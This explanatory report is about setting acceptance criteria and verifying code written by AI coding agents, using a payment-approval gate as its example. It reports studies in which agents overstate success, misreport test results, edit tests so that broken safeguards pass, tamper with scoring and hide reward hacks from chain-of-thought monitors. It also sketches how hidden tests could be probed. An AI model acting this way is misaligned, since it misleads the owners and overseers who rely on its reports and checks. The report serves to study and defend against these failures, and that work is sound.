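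Other training projects therefore check the specification too. *SpecRL* (2026) gives no reward for a postcondition that is just "true", because a vacuous specification that verifies could otherwise score higher than a serious attempt that fails. *TLA-Prover* (2026) uses mutation testing to exclude rules that no fault could break.

### Specifications written beside faulty code

An agent that isn't trying to cheat may still copy a mistake such as `amount > 10000` from the code into the postcondition, as it might into a test, and the proof will then succeed. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured this with C programs that people wrote for programming contests. Three models received each requirement with a program, without being told whether the program was correct, and wrote a formal specification. A faithful specification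 should have made the proof fail if the program was faulty.

Each model wrote a specification classified as correct for only about a quarter of the 903 faulty programs. This count is conservative because it excludes specifications too complex to classify. The dangerous outcome, a faulty program passing verification, was much rarer and happened 185 times across the three models. In 111 of those cases the specification followed the program's wrong behaviour, and in the other 74 it was too weak. An automatic method made these classifications and agreed only moderately with human reviewers.

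Zhong and colleagues found the same tendency in executable checks on *SpecGuardBench*, where a faulty reference made every agent's checks less faithful.

GPT-5.5's specifications led to a successful proof for 25.2% of the 500 correct programs and 3.7% of the faulty ones. If a program has a 70% chance of being correct beforehand, Bayes' rule puts the chance at about 94% after a successful proof. With GPT-5.4-mini, where the rates were 14.6% and 9.2%, the chance rises only to about 79%. A failed proof is only weak evidence of a fault with either model, because proofs also failed for most correct programs. With GPT-5.5, it lowers the chance from 70% to about 64%.

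A less formal method did better on a subset of the same programs. GPT-5.5 traced each program's behaviour in ordinary language and judged whether it met the requirement. It accepted 87.5% of the correct programs and 6.4% of the faulty ones. This method proves nothing about untested inputs, but it was far more likely than the formal one to recognise a correct program. Wang and colleagues switched off the models' extended reasoning, which may have hurt the formal specifications in particular.

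Deriving the conditions from the requirement before looking at the code did little to solve this problem, raising the number of correct specifications for faulty programs only from 676 to 680 across the three models. Adding rounds of revision raised the number to 799, but GPT-5.5 did slightly worse with them. Feedback from the verifier can lead a model to change the specification to match faulty code, because that is the easiest way to make a proof succeed. It is therefore safer to finalize the specification before the agent starts than to let the agent revise the specification and code together.

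A successful proof is reliable evidence, but a failed one could mean a bad specification or a weak prover, as Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) emphasise in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* They tested model-written specifications for the HumanEval exercises by trying to prove that the specifications accepted right outputs and rejected wrong ones. The best model, from late 2025, succeeded on 28% of the exercises. But when the same model tried to prove that specifications written by human experts accepted the right outputs, it succeeded on only 30%. Most of the failures may therefore come from the difficulty of the proofs rather than from bad specifications.

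### Which controls suit proof

Proof works best when a control is an exact rule about values the program handles and is implemented in a small amount of code. Thresholds, spending limits and permission checks often fit this description. Some of the transfer gate's requirements fit it better than others.

| Requirement | What a proof can establish | What it leaves to other checks |
|---|---|---|
| R1, approval | No large payment leaves the gate without a valid token | Whether a human really issued the tokens |
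| R2, single use | `redeem` accepts a token once and for one payee | Whether the list of used tokens survives a restart |
| R3, no answer | The gate refuses if `redeem` returns "no answer" | Whether a silent service leads to that result or to an endless wait |
| R4, logging | Every refusal calls the logging function | Whether the entry reaches the disk |
| R5, no other route | No verified function pays except through `transfer` | Code outside the verified part |

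R1 is the strongest candidate for a proof. Its specification is one line long, and the proof covers the amounts and payees that nobody tested. R2 is also suitable if the owner has the code of `redeem`. But a precondition and postcondition describe one call at a time, so checking what happens when two requests use the same token at once requires a verifier that supports concurrent programs.

R3 and R4 depend more on the world outside the program. A test that disconnects the approval service may reveal more about R3 than a proof that assumes how the connection behaves. Ma and colleagues met a similar limit when they extended their method to 266 larger Python tasks. In 22 of those tasks, no verifier could check the change because it had no effect that preconditions and postconditions could describe. Most of these changes only renamed or moved code, but some concerned side effects, and writing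 a log entry is also a side effect.

Proof could establish R5 more firmly than any test, but R5 is also the requirement that takes the most work to prove. Every function that could reach the bank, such as a refund routine, needs its own postcondition, and all of that code must be in a form the verifier accepts. Few programs meet that condition. When the Verus researchers looked for open-source systems verified with their tool, they found eight, with fewer than 200,000 lines of code in total. For most payment programs, it will be more practical to check R5 by searching the code for calls to the bank and recording payments during tests, and to use proof only for the gate itself.

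For a control such as the protection of private data, there is nothing to prove until the owner has decided which data to protect.

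## How far can the agent's own report or another model's review be trusted?

The agent usually runs whichever checks the owner chooses and then writes a report on its work. Many owners read little else. A report on the transfer gate might end: "I tested the gate with the approval service disconnected. The test passed. The gate now refuses large transfers when the service is down."

These three sentences need different evidence. The record of the agent's commands shows whether the event in the first sentence happened, and the test's output shows the result described in the second. The third is about R3, and whether it follows from the other two depends on what the test checked. Suppose the agent ran the weak test from the mutation example, which sends €12,000 while the service is down and passes if the program does not crash. A gate that pays out during an outage would pass that test, so the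 first two sentences would be true and the third false. The owner can't discover this without reading the test.

An accurate report would read, "With the approval service disconnected, a €12,000 transfer did not crash the program. I did not check whether any money moved."

### Claims that go further than the work

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examines 339 claims that coding agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after a developer challenged them. The claims come from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents. The researchers compared the claims with the records of the agents' work and sorted them into four categories, with some claims in more than one. The examples in the last column apply the categories to the gate.

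| Category | Claims | Example for the transfer gate |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 235 (69.3%) | "All large payments now need approval", although refunds bypass the gate |
| Misreported observations | 45 (13.3%) | "All 20 tests passed", although one crashed before reporting |
| Faulty explanations | 42 (12.4%) | "The test failed because the service was slow", although nothing in the record shows this |
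| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | "The live gate passed its tests", although the tests ran on a version that nobody had installed |

The 69.3% is a share of claims already known to be unfaithful, so it doesn't mean most reports overstate success. To measure how common unfaithful claims are, Yang and colleagues separately sampled 435 reports, each from a different session, and checked their claims against the records. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%) and three or more in 57.

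Some agents did real work but overstated what it showed. One agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for its host program, and the test succeeded in 19 milliseconds. The agent told the user that the plugin should start normally, but the plugin hung at the next attempt. Another agent reported "All clean" after filtering a code checker's output down to a line that gave the number of files checked, which showed only that the check had run.

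False claims about safety controls are probably underrepresented among the 339. A developer soon notices when a plugin hangs, but few people try to send €12,000 without approval, so developers would rarely challenge a false claim about R1.

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSWE*, examined the reports agents wrote after building or improving other AI agents. Of 61 final reports, 40 claimed completion and 21 admitted that the work was incomplete or had failed. The agents' own records contradicted nine of the completion claims and none of the admissions. If the nine contradictions had been distributed at random among the 61 reports, the probability that all of them would be in completion claims is less than 2%. But with only 21 admissions, the true contradiction rate for admissions could still be as high as about 14% by the 3/n rule. An admission of failure is also harder to contradict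 than a claim of success.

In four of the nine cases, the agent vouched for code that it had never run in its final form. GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its program worked on both example cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run. An agent that tests the transfer gate and then makes a final edit could mislead the owner in the same way.

A report can be consistent with the builder's records even when the program is bad. On the ten tasks that required a complete new agent, only three of 50 deliveries scored above 50 out of 100 on cases the builders had not seen. Wang and colleagues counted a low score against a report only if the builder's own records had already shown the problem.

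*AgentSWE* also shows that a finished program can misreport what it did. Of 33 modified products, 13 reported at least one outcome that their own logs or stored data contradicted. One reported applying a change exactly once when it had not applied it at all. For the gate, a log entry reading "transfer refused" therefore satisfies R4 but is weak evidence for R1, so the tester still has to check the bank balance.

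Data from everyday use suggest that misreporting is a persistent problem. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 sessions from September 2024 to April 2026 and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to what an agent had done. Inaccurate reporting occurred in 22.58% of those episodes. In more than a quarter of these cases, the agent had also violated an explicit instruction, for example by reporting that it had met a condition when it had not. These cases are the closest the study comes to a missing safety control.

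The share of misalignment episodes involving inaccurate reporting rose over time, but the overall rate of misalignment per user message fell, so misreports may not have become more frequent in absolute terms. One explanation Tang and colleagues offer is that training rewards working code and confident completion more readily than honest reporting, because honesty is harder to measure.

### Comparing the report with the record

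Another model can check a report against the agent's commands and their output. Yang and colleagues built a detector to do this with GPT-6 Astra, using their categories to tell it what to look for. They tested it on 2,356 claims from their sampled reports and scored it against their own annotations.

The detector caught 86.98% of the unfaithful claims, while the same model caught only 59.71% when simply asked to find them. The detector also raised fewer false alarms. Of the claims it flagged, 90.93% were unfaithful, compared with 78.75% for the simple request.

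About 80% of all the claims in this test were faithful, compared with 96.67% of those the detector did not flag. This is a useful gain for a check that doesn't run the program, though Yang and colleagues warn that their annotations may share errors with the detector. The detector can also be too strict. It flagged a claim that installing software had created a certain file because the agent had not looked for the file afterwards, although installation normally creates it.

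A correct verdict does not guarantee that a model has understood the evidence, and a model can also get the facts right but fail to give the right verdict. Gao (2026), in *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion*, gave models the records of software checks and scored the facts they reported separately from their verdicts. In one condition, a Qwen3 model got the facts right in 40 of 50 responses but the verdict right in only 32. In eight responses, it had the facts it needed but wrongly declined to give a verdict.

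In another of Gao's experiments, by contrast, all 122 verdicts that the models delivered were correct, but 16 of the responses misreported the facts and another 11 claimed more than the check covered. An owner who checked only the verdicts would have found no errors, although more than a fifth of the responses contained one that could mislead whoever worked on the code next.

Gao also followed agents as they repaired real projects, and found a repair that passed its test without doing what the task asked. In Django, a web framework, programs can write text to an output object that may hold it for a while before sending it on. Calling `flush` should send the waiting text immediately, but one of Django's output wrappers did not pass this call on. Qwen3-Coder made every write send its text immediately, but calling `flush` explicitly still did not work.

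The project's test wrote some text, called `flush`, wrote again, and then checked whether the underlying output had been flushed at any point. The writes had already flushed it, so the test passed. When Gao cleared the record between the first write and the `flush` call, the repair failed. The repair also made the program crash on output objects without a `flush` function, which had worked before.

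A test of R4 could have the same weakness. If the test causes a refusal and then checks only that the log isn't empty, an entry from an earlier transfer will make it pass. To confirm that the refusal was logged, the tester has to empty the log first or look for an entry with the right payee and amount.

In another of Gao's cases, an agent's edit broke a function that the test runner needed, so neither of the two requested test suites ran any tests. The agent still claimed to have fixed the problem. The repair experiments used two fairly small open models on 31 tasks, so they show how such errors arise but not how often the best current agents make them.

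### What the agent writes while it works

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. An owner might look there for an admission, such as a plan to refuse only the €12,000 transfer that appears in the tests. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends monitoring this reasoning alongside other safety methods, but warns that monitoring misses some misbehaviour and that its usefulness may be fragile.

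An accident at Google showed how training can make a model's written reasoning a less reliable record of what it did. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was also applied to the model's written reasoning. The figures come from a passage in the model's safety report, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon*, which *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes. The share of reward hacks that the model left unmentioned in its reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end. The use of words related to hacking fell by 61%, while features of the solutions that indicate hacking became 26% more common.

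If the number of hacks also increased by 26%, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number that the model mentioned would have fallen from about 89 to 80. Someone who counted only the mentioned hacks would have seen a drop of about a tenth, even though the total had risen.

In a comparable run where the penalty was computed without access to the reasoning, the model mentioned hacks at about the same rate throughout. This suggests that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them in the affected run. That run was small and did not contribute to any production model, so the effect may differ in size in the agents people use.

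Other parts of model development can make reasoning less informative. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines two abilities that would let a model avoid detection: solving problems without writing the steps down, and controlling what it writes. Better base models and some architecture changes improved the first ability. Reinforcement learning (training by reward) and training on text written by other models could increase the second. The researchers call these abilities imperfect measures of how easy a model is to monitor, but expect monitoring to become harder as models grow more capable.

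A plan to special-case a test in the agent's reasoning is strong evidence against the code, but finding no such plan is only weak evidence in the code's favour. The reasoning also won't show that a control is missing if the agent never thought of it.

### Review by a second model

A reviewer who reads the code can find faults that no test triggers. The condition `amount == 12000` looks suspicious even if every test uses that amount. A reviewer can also notice that nothing calls the function `requires_approval`, or that a refund routine sends money directly through `bank.send`. A second model can review every change this way, even when there is more code than most people would be willing to read.

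How well a reviewing model does depends on the size of the program and on the question it is asked. In *EvilGenie* and *ImpossibleBench*, models detected gaming much less reliably in large projects than in short programs. In *AgentSWE*, GPT-5.6 Sol graded the source code of 50 newly built agents without running them. Excluding the weakest builder's agents, its grades barely distinguished those that scored zero when run (an average of 44.2 out of 100) from the rest (45.8).

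Most of the failed runs in that study ended in an error or ran out of time, and such failures are much easier to detect by running the program than by reading it. The grade also combined eight qualities, including maintainability. A model might well do better on a narrower question, such as whether any route to `bank.send` avoids the approval check. Still, the result is a good reason not to accept a program just because a model has read it and found it complete.

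The second model may also make the same mistakes as the first. Two checks that each miss 20% of broken gates, as in the earlier example, together miss between 4% and 20%, depending on how far their errors overlap. If both have the miss rate m, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then

P(both miss) = m² + ρ · m(1 − m)

With m = 20% and ρ = 0.5, both miss 12% of the broken gates, three times as many as if they erred independently.

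Goel, Strüber and colleagues measured this kind of overlap in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). Two accurate models often agree because both are usually right, so the researchers looked at how far their mistakes overlap beyond what accuracy alone would produce. They found that the overlap grows as models become more capable, and that models acting as judges give higher scores to models similar to themselves. These findings undermine the assumption that a reviewer from another company errs independently, but they come from older models answering benchmark questions, so they don't supply a value of ρ for code review in late 2026. The two small experiments with a tester from another provider gave conflicting results.

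An agent and its reviewer sometimes make the same error because they work from the same information. A reviewer who judges the gate against R1 to R5 has no reason to object that tokens carry no amount, because none of those requirements calls for one. Switching to a different model does not help if it receives the same incomplete requirements.

A reviewer can also pick up errors from the agent's own report. Yang and colleagues cite research in which an AI system that simulated an agent's environment learned to add assurances of success to its predictions, which raised its scores from an AI judge without making the predictions more accurate. An explanation also misled the *ImpossibleBench* monitor that accepted "backward compatibility" as an excuse. A reviewer can avoid some of this influence by examining the requirement, the code and the command record before reading the agent's report.

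### Review by people

People do catch agents' mistakes. Tang and colleagues found 1,504 episodes in which a problem was visibly resolved. In 91.49% of these, the agent corrected the problem only after the developer objected. Agents corrected themselves in just 2.99%. These figures show how much the process depends on people, but they don't measure how often human review succeeds, because the study includes only problems that a developer noticed and mentioned.

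Developers probably leave many unfaithful claims in agents' reports unchallenged. Tang's percentages imply about 3,600 objections to inaccurate reports in 20,574 sessions, so at most 18% of sessions contained one. Yang and colleagues checked one report from each session they sampled and found an unfaithful claim in 37% of the reports. The comparison is inexact because the two studies sampled different sessions, some developers fix a problem without mentioning it, and some of the unfaithful claims were too minor to be worth an objection.

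Reviewers can also rely on a description of the code instead of checking the code itself. Yang and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which a programmer relied on a comment describing behaviour the program did not have. A reviewer of the gate could similarly trust a comment reading "refuse if the approval service is down" even if the code does not refuse. Acceptance by a project's maintainers does not show that they examined the tests closely either, since maintainers in Banik and colleagues' study accepted most of the changes that had weak tests.

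None of this measures how often human reviewers fail to notice a missing safety control in agent-written code. Measuring that would require giving reviewers a mix of correct programs and programs with known missing controls, then counting how many of each they accept. Studies of ordinary sessions can't measure it, because the logs contain no objection when nobody notices that a control is missing.

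Even careful reviewers with plenty of time need adequate records. Two members of Yang's team independently classified the disputed claims and agreed fairly well, averaging 0.757 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But they could not classify another 56 of the 395 claims collected, about one in seven, because the records did not show what state the work had been in. A reviewer of the R3 claim would have the same difficulty if the agent had recorded only "passed", and not which version it tested, how it disconnected the approval service, or what the bank balance was afterwards.

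## How should acceptance criteria be set so that passing them means something?

A record that reads only "passed" leaves out which build ran, what the test tried and who wrote it. (A build is the finished, installable version of a program.) An owner can settle most of this before the agent writes any code. For one control, it takes six steps:

1. State the requirement and what the program must refuse.
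2. Have someone other than the implementing agent write the checks.
3. Keep some of the checks hidden from that agent.
4. Remove the control on purpose and confirm that each check fails.
5. Run the checks where the agent cannot reach them, on the build that will go live.
6. Record who checked what, and on which build.

R3, which requires the transfer gate to refuse a transfer if the approval service does not answer, shows what the steps involve.

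### Before the agent starts

To test R3, the owner has to decide how long silence must last before it counts as no answer. If the owner chooses 30 seconds, the criterion is that after 30 seconds of silence, a €12,000 transfer with a valid token returns REFUSED, the bank sends nothing and the log gains an entry. The owner also has to decide whether a €50 transfer still goes through during an outage, because R3 leaves this open.

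Agents can find such questions, but they may ask too many. A team at Salesforce requires a specification that lists assumptions, open questions and failure conditions before any coding starts. In *Why AI-Generated Code Is Easy but Engineering Trust Is Hard*, Pandey recounts that the agents at first sent engineers nearly every question, although the existing code already answered most of them. The team then told agents to look up whatever the project could answer and to ask people only for decisions. On one feature, the only question left was whether disconnecting a field from its data should clear the whole value or keep the fixed part. The question about €50 transfers also needs a person's decision. This is a company's own account of two pieces of work, so it shows that people can sort questions this way, but not that sorting them reduces faults.

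*BackendForge* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides an example to follow for the second step. Its benchmark has 56 tasks in which an agent builds the server side of an application from a written specification. One agent wrote tests from the specification, another rejected tests that the specification did not support, and a third then built a reference program. Next, the test-writing agent looked for requirements that the program violated. The researchers kept a test that exposed a violation only if the specification supported the test and a repaired reference program passed every test so far.

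This second round added 640 tests to the original 7,250, and the share of tasks on which GPT-5.5 passed every test fell from 55.4% to 28.6%. About 30% of the added tests concerned authorisation, compared with 14% of the original ones, so even a large suite written from the specification had missed many authorisation faults. The fall is so large partly because one failed test fails the whole task. An owner could still copy the method by asking a second agent, working only from R1 to R5, to break a draft of the gate.

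The third step is to hold back some of these tests from the implementing agent. The agent might see the test in which the approval service doesn't reply, but not the ones in which the service replies too late or sends an unreadable reply. The owner should hide only the test inputs and still tell the agent every rule being tested, since it can't be expected to meet a requirement it wasn't given.

Hidden tests can leak by accident. In the first run of their experiment, Cuadron and Gupta graded each request inside the agent's own workspace and saved the result, so the agent that handled the next request found the tests for all the earlier ones, including names and conventions that later tests relied on. In the corrected run, they graded a disposable copy of the code.

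### Testing the checker

A check of R3 should fail on a gate that pays out when the approval service does not respond. The Salesforce team runs each new test before the agent writes the feature and confirms that it fails for the expected reason. The reason matters, since a test of R3 might fail only because its stand-in for the approval service did not start.

In *Can Coding Agents Migrate to Post-Quantum Cryptography?*, Alquwayfili (2026) tested a whole checker this way. The agents had to convert a file-signing program to ML-DSA, a signature method designed to resist quantum computers. The checker ran 40 checks, many of which exchanged keys and signatures with OpenSSL, a separate and widely used cryptography program.

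Before scoring any agent, Alquwayfili ran the checker on a correct program, which passed all 40 checks, and on 16 validation controls with deliberate faults. Some controls accepted every signature, some returned the wrong error code, and some used the wrong context, a label that the signer and verifier must share. Others tested for faults in the checker itself. The checker caught all 16, including when it ran in the isolated setup used for scoring.

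A perfect score on 16 cases is good evidence that the checker works at all, but weak evidence about its miss rate. The 16 cases are not a random sample of the faults that agents make, and even if they were, the true miss rate could be as high as 17% at 95% confidence.

The owner of the transfer gate could build a similar collection. It would include two correct gates written in different ways, to reveal false alarms, and several faulty ones: the two-line gate, the gate that special-cases €12,000, one that refuses everything and one that pays when the service doesn't respond. Submitting no work at all is also a useful test. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes an audit in which a "null agent" only repeated each instruction. Any credit such an agent earns points to a faulty check.

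The collection should also contain a gate that crashes when the approval service stops responding. This gate sends no money, so a test that checks only the bank balance would pass it, even though the crash might stop every other payment too. Alquwayfili's checker looks for crashes and timeouts before it interprets the program's answer, so a crash cannot count as a correct rejection.

A refusal can also come too early to prove that the control works. If the test's stand-in service issues tokens that the gate cannot read, the gate will refuse both the first and second use of a token. The check of R2 therefore has to confirm that the first payment went through.

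### Running the checks on the right build

The fifth step guards against an agent that changes the checks, which it may do without intending to cheat. Many agents now keep notes between sessions. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) had Claude models spend ten sessions repairing outdated tests. The models often noted a rule such as "when a test disagrees, update the test". The researchers then gave them 50 programs with a correct test and a broken safeguard. The models could not edit the safeguard, so they should have left the test failing and reported the problem.

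In one program, a permission check gave unknown users administrator rights. Models with notes altered the test so that it no longer detected this fault in 33 of 60 runs, compared with none of 15 runs without notes. Across all 50 programs, about four in five of the altered tests made the same call as before but expected the faulty result. Counting tests or assertions would not reveal such a change.

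An agent that correctly updated the gate's tests after the owner changed the threshold might later change the R3 test too, when it should not. Such edits do no harm if the deciding run uses the owner's copy of the checks. Alquwayfili rebuilt each program from a read-only copy of the agent's code, tested it on fresh inputs, and confirmed that neither the agent nor the program could reach the checker's files. The owner should then install exactly the build that passed and compare its digital fingerprint with the one on every server, a check that Knight Capital's eighth server would have failed.

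The final step is the record. The table shows what it might contain for one build of the imaginary payment program.

| | What the check tried | Who wrote it | Deliberate fault it caught | Result on build 41 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | €10,000 with no token, then with a forged one | Tester | `>=` changed to `>`; token check deleted | Refused; no money moved |
| R2 | One token used twice, for the wrong payee, and by two requests at once | Tester | Token not marked as used; payee not compared | First two refused; third test not run |
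| R3 | €12,000 while the service was silent, late or unreadable | Second agent, from the specification | Silence treated as approval | Refused each time; no money moved |
| R4 | Log emptied, then one refusal caused | Tester | Logging line deleted | One matching entry |
| R5 | Code search for bank calls; every operation run with payments recorded | Outside reviewer | Refund routine that pays directly | No other route found |

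The owner should not accept build 41 yet, because nobody has tested R2 with simultaneous requests or shown, by introducing a deliberate fault, that such a test would catch it. *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* recommends a fuller record that includes a log of every file change, regardless of who made it, and signed statements from the people who repeated the work.

### An owner who could not read the code

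The case study by Ferris and Bonilla shows how much of this a person without software engineering training can do. One agent wrote the healthcare platform's code, and another reviewed each change without seeing the first agent's conversation. The operator then tried the change on a private copy of the platform. Nothing went live without her approval, and the agents had no access to production data. Her version of the fourth step was to have failures recreated on purpose.

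Trying the private copy worked well for anything she could see, but the clearest failures involved things she couldn't, such as whether the monitored backups were usable. To check that, somebody has to restore a backup and open the records.

Ferris and Bonilla draw four questions from these incidents: whether the check observes the outcome itself, whether there is evidence that the check ran, whether missing results stay visible, and how much can happen automatically if the check is wrong. The last question comes from the monitor that misclassified legitimate work as a failure and kept trying to repair it. A monitor on the transfer gate should therefore alert a person if approvals seem stuck. It should not bypass the approval service, because then one false alarm would remove the control.

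The study covered a single platform and had no comparison group, so it can't show that the process reduced defects or produced a secure platform. The operator helped design the process she described, although the researchers checked her account against project records where they could. The reviewing agents came from the same model family as the model that wrote the code, so they may have missed the same problems.

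### When two checks miss the same faults

A second check adds less if it misses the same faults as the first. Suppose 70% of gates work, and each check accepts 20% of the broken gates and rejects 5% of the working ones. A pass on one check raises the chance that a gate works to 92%. A pass on a second, independent check raises it to 98%, because only 4% of broken gates pass both. Requiring both passes also rejects nearly 10% of working gates. If the second check makes exactly the same errors as the first, the chance stays at 92%.

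Alquwayfili's study contains an example of a shared blind spot. A simple way to test a signing program is to have it sign a file and then verify its own signature. Twelve of 160 attempts by smaller models passed this test but failed the external checks. In two of them, the program stored its keys in the wrong format and its loader made the matching mistake when reading them back, but OpenSSL rejected the keys at once.

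The self-test accepted those 12 of the 40 programs that compiled but were wrong, or 30%. The reliability of a pass depended heavily on the model. All eight Qwen3-Coder programs that passed the self-test were wrong, while all 36 that passed from Qwen3.8 in its main configuration were right. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 each passed all 40 checks in two trials, but two trials are too few to estimate how often the best agents make this kind of mistake.

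The transfer gate could hide the same problem if one agent wrote both the gate and the stand-in for the approval service. The agent might assume the service always sends a readable answer, so the gate wouldn't handle an empty one and the stand-in would never send one. A tester could avoid this by using the real service, or a stand-in that someone else wrote from the service's documentation.

An owner can estimate how much two checks' misses overlap by running both on the same set of broken gates. Suppose there are 50 gates and each check wrongly accepts ten. If the checks were independent, about two gates would get past both. If eight do, the pair misses 16%, compared with 20% for one check alone, so the second check adds little.

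### When the criteria become a target

A hidden test stays hidden only if the agent learns little from its results. Suppose a secret test sends an unapproved transfer of an amount between €10,000 and €1 million, and the agent learns only whether its gate passed. The agent could submit a gate that refuses only amounts in the lower half of that range, use the result to tell which half contains the test amount, and repeat the process on that half. After about 20 submissions, it would know the exact amount and could write a special case for it.

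Limited feedback can also help an agent do honest work. Guo and colleagues let DeepSeek V4 Pro run their complete hidden test suite during development, but told it only whether its program passed and, if not, whether it failed during building, startup or testing. The number of tasks it solved rose from two to seven out of 56. Most of this gain may well have come from honest repairs, because the feedback contained so little detail. But the same suite also produced the final score, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the gain came from fitting the programs to those tests.

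The danger is real with enough attempts. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) studies leaderboards that score many submissions on one hidden test set. If the leaderboard tracks only the best overall score, the test set needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of submissions, k. If it reports on many criteria, so that different weightings produce different winners, the required size can grow with √k. For 10,000 submissions, the natural logarithm is about 9 and the square root is 100, although constants also affect the actual sizes.

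Allouah and Duchi then attacked stored results from four real benchmarks. The attacker falsely reached first place in 95% of trials on average when the leaderboard showed scores by task, compared with 49% when it showed only new overall records. The attacks used between 2,048 and 32,768 submissions, and Allouah and Duchi cite reassuring evidence from ordinary competitions. An owner who allows one agent five attempts at the gate faces little risk from this effect. A company that runs thousands of agents against the same hidden suite, and tells each one which requirement failed, is much closer to the conditions of the attack.

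*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) describes an algorithm for safely reusing hidden data. For a payment gate, it is simpler to generate fresh inputs for each attempt, limit the number of attempts, and keep one set of tests for a single final run.

Pressure from users also matters. When users repeatedly pushed coding agents to raise a score on an evaluation whose answers were in the workspace, *Chasing the Public Score* (2026) observed agents exploiting those answers in all 34 tasks. In *SpecBench*, Zhao and colleagues found that the gap between visible and held-out results persisted as agents kept working, and that the worst gaps often grew.

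Checks can also shape the model itself if developers use them as rewards in reinforcement learning. When a test accepts broken code, training rewards whatever behavior produced that code. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) examined this problem in Alibaba's Qwen-Turbo. The model fitted its code to visible tests in 30% of training runs and tampered with the scoring software in 8%. Neither behavior was associated with a higher pass rate, because the team had already closed many loopholes. But in the 4% of runs where the model retrieved an existing solution, it passed 72% of the time, compared with 60% overall, so training on the tests alone would tend to encourage retrieval.

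The team added a monitor that looked for such shortcuts and reduced the reward for using them. Across three benchmarks, the share of runs that passed with a shortcut averaged 28.57% without the monitor and 0.56% with it. Passes without a detected shortcut rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. The team used the same monitor to penalise shortcuts and to count them, so runs that passed with a shortcut it missed would be counted as passes without one. The team therefore keeps reviewing new runs for unfamiliar shortcuts, and argues that no fixed reward stays effective as models improve.

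*CoHARL* (2026) mentions a pilot in which developers trained a small model with a reward that combined test results and a judge's scores. The model's rate of fabricated completion rose from 31% to 78% within ten training steps.

Most owners don't train models, but the agents they use may have learned from public tests similar to the owners' checks. Owners can keep their checks private and rerun the collection of broken gates whenever they change models. When they add a stronger check, they should also run it on the live build.

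### What aviation requires

Aviation has long had formal rules for much of this. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, sets requirements according to the worst effect a fault could have, from Level A for catastrophic failures to Level E, which has no objectives. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) explains that the US regulator accepts the standard but does not require it. Developers who use it should meet every objective for their level and keep the evidence. Before modifying approved software, they have to work out what the change affects and what to verify again.

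At Level A, developers must be able to trace each requirement to code and tests, and each piece of code back to a requirement. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) explains that code with no requirement behind it counts against the developer even if it works. Tests of R1 to R5 could easily miss a debugging shortcut in the transfer gate, but this rule would expose it.

*Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018) sets out the reasoning behind the standard as an explicit argument. At Levels A and B, the argument includes a separate one about independence, meaning that someone other than the developer does certain verification work. Holloway and Graydon also observe that the whole argument relies on the system requirements. Perfect traceability would therefore not reveal that R1 permits split payments.

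The standard also requires a team to qualify a tool before relying on its results without fully checking them by hand, as *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) explains. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of one program verifier, warns that each release that changes the tool's capabilities may require qualifying it again. The same problem would arise with an AI reviewer each time its supplier replaced the model.

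### Objections to strict criteria

The case for strict criteria is that ordinary use seldom reveals a missing control, so an attacker may be the first to notice it. The obvious objection is that strict checking takes time. An agent can write thousands of lines in minutes, but *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* estimates that validating them can take days or weeks. Requiring six steps for every feature would cancel much of the time the owner saved by using an agent.

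The owner can answer this as aviation does, by reserving the full procedure for the parts that could do serious harm. The gate is about ten lines long, and the owner can reuse its checks and broken versions for every later build. Alquwayfili's checker took about 11 seconds to score a program that compiled, though that figure leaves out the work of designing the checker, which probably took longer.

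The objection about delay is harder to answer. If the bank changes its systems on a Friday and payments stop, strict criteria will hold up the repair. The owner can decide in advance to let small payments resume first while large ones wait for the full checks. Some suppliers will still be paid late, and the owner has to weigh that against the risk of an unapproved transfer.

False alarms increase with the number of checks. If 20 independent checks each reject 2% of correct gates, a third of correct gates will fail at least one. Guo and colleagues rejected 113 proposed tests, mostly because the tests required behavior that the specification did not support. For example, when a user deletes an item that doesn't exist, some programs report an error and others report success. A test that requires one of these results is wrong unless the specification requires it too.

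The Salesforce team lets its AI judge turn a pass into a failure but never a failure into a pass. This prevents the judge from accepting a persuasive explanation in place of missing evidence, but it would also make every false alarm final. The owner therefore needs a separate way to correct a faulty check. Someone other than the implementing agent should decide whether the requirement supports the correction, record the reason, and run the corrected check on the known good and bad gates again.

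Finally, some controls depend on what happens after release. R1 requires human approval, and no earlier test can show that the approver will read the fortieth request of the afternoon as carefully as the first. The owner can set criteria for this too, for instance by limiting total payments during the first month and occasionally including a test request that should be refused. If the approver accepts it, the control has failed even though the code is correct.
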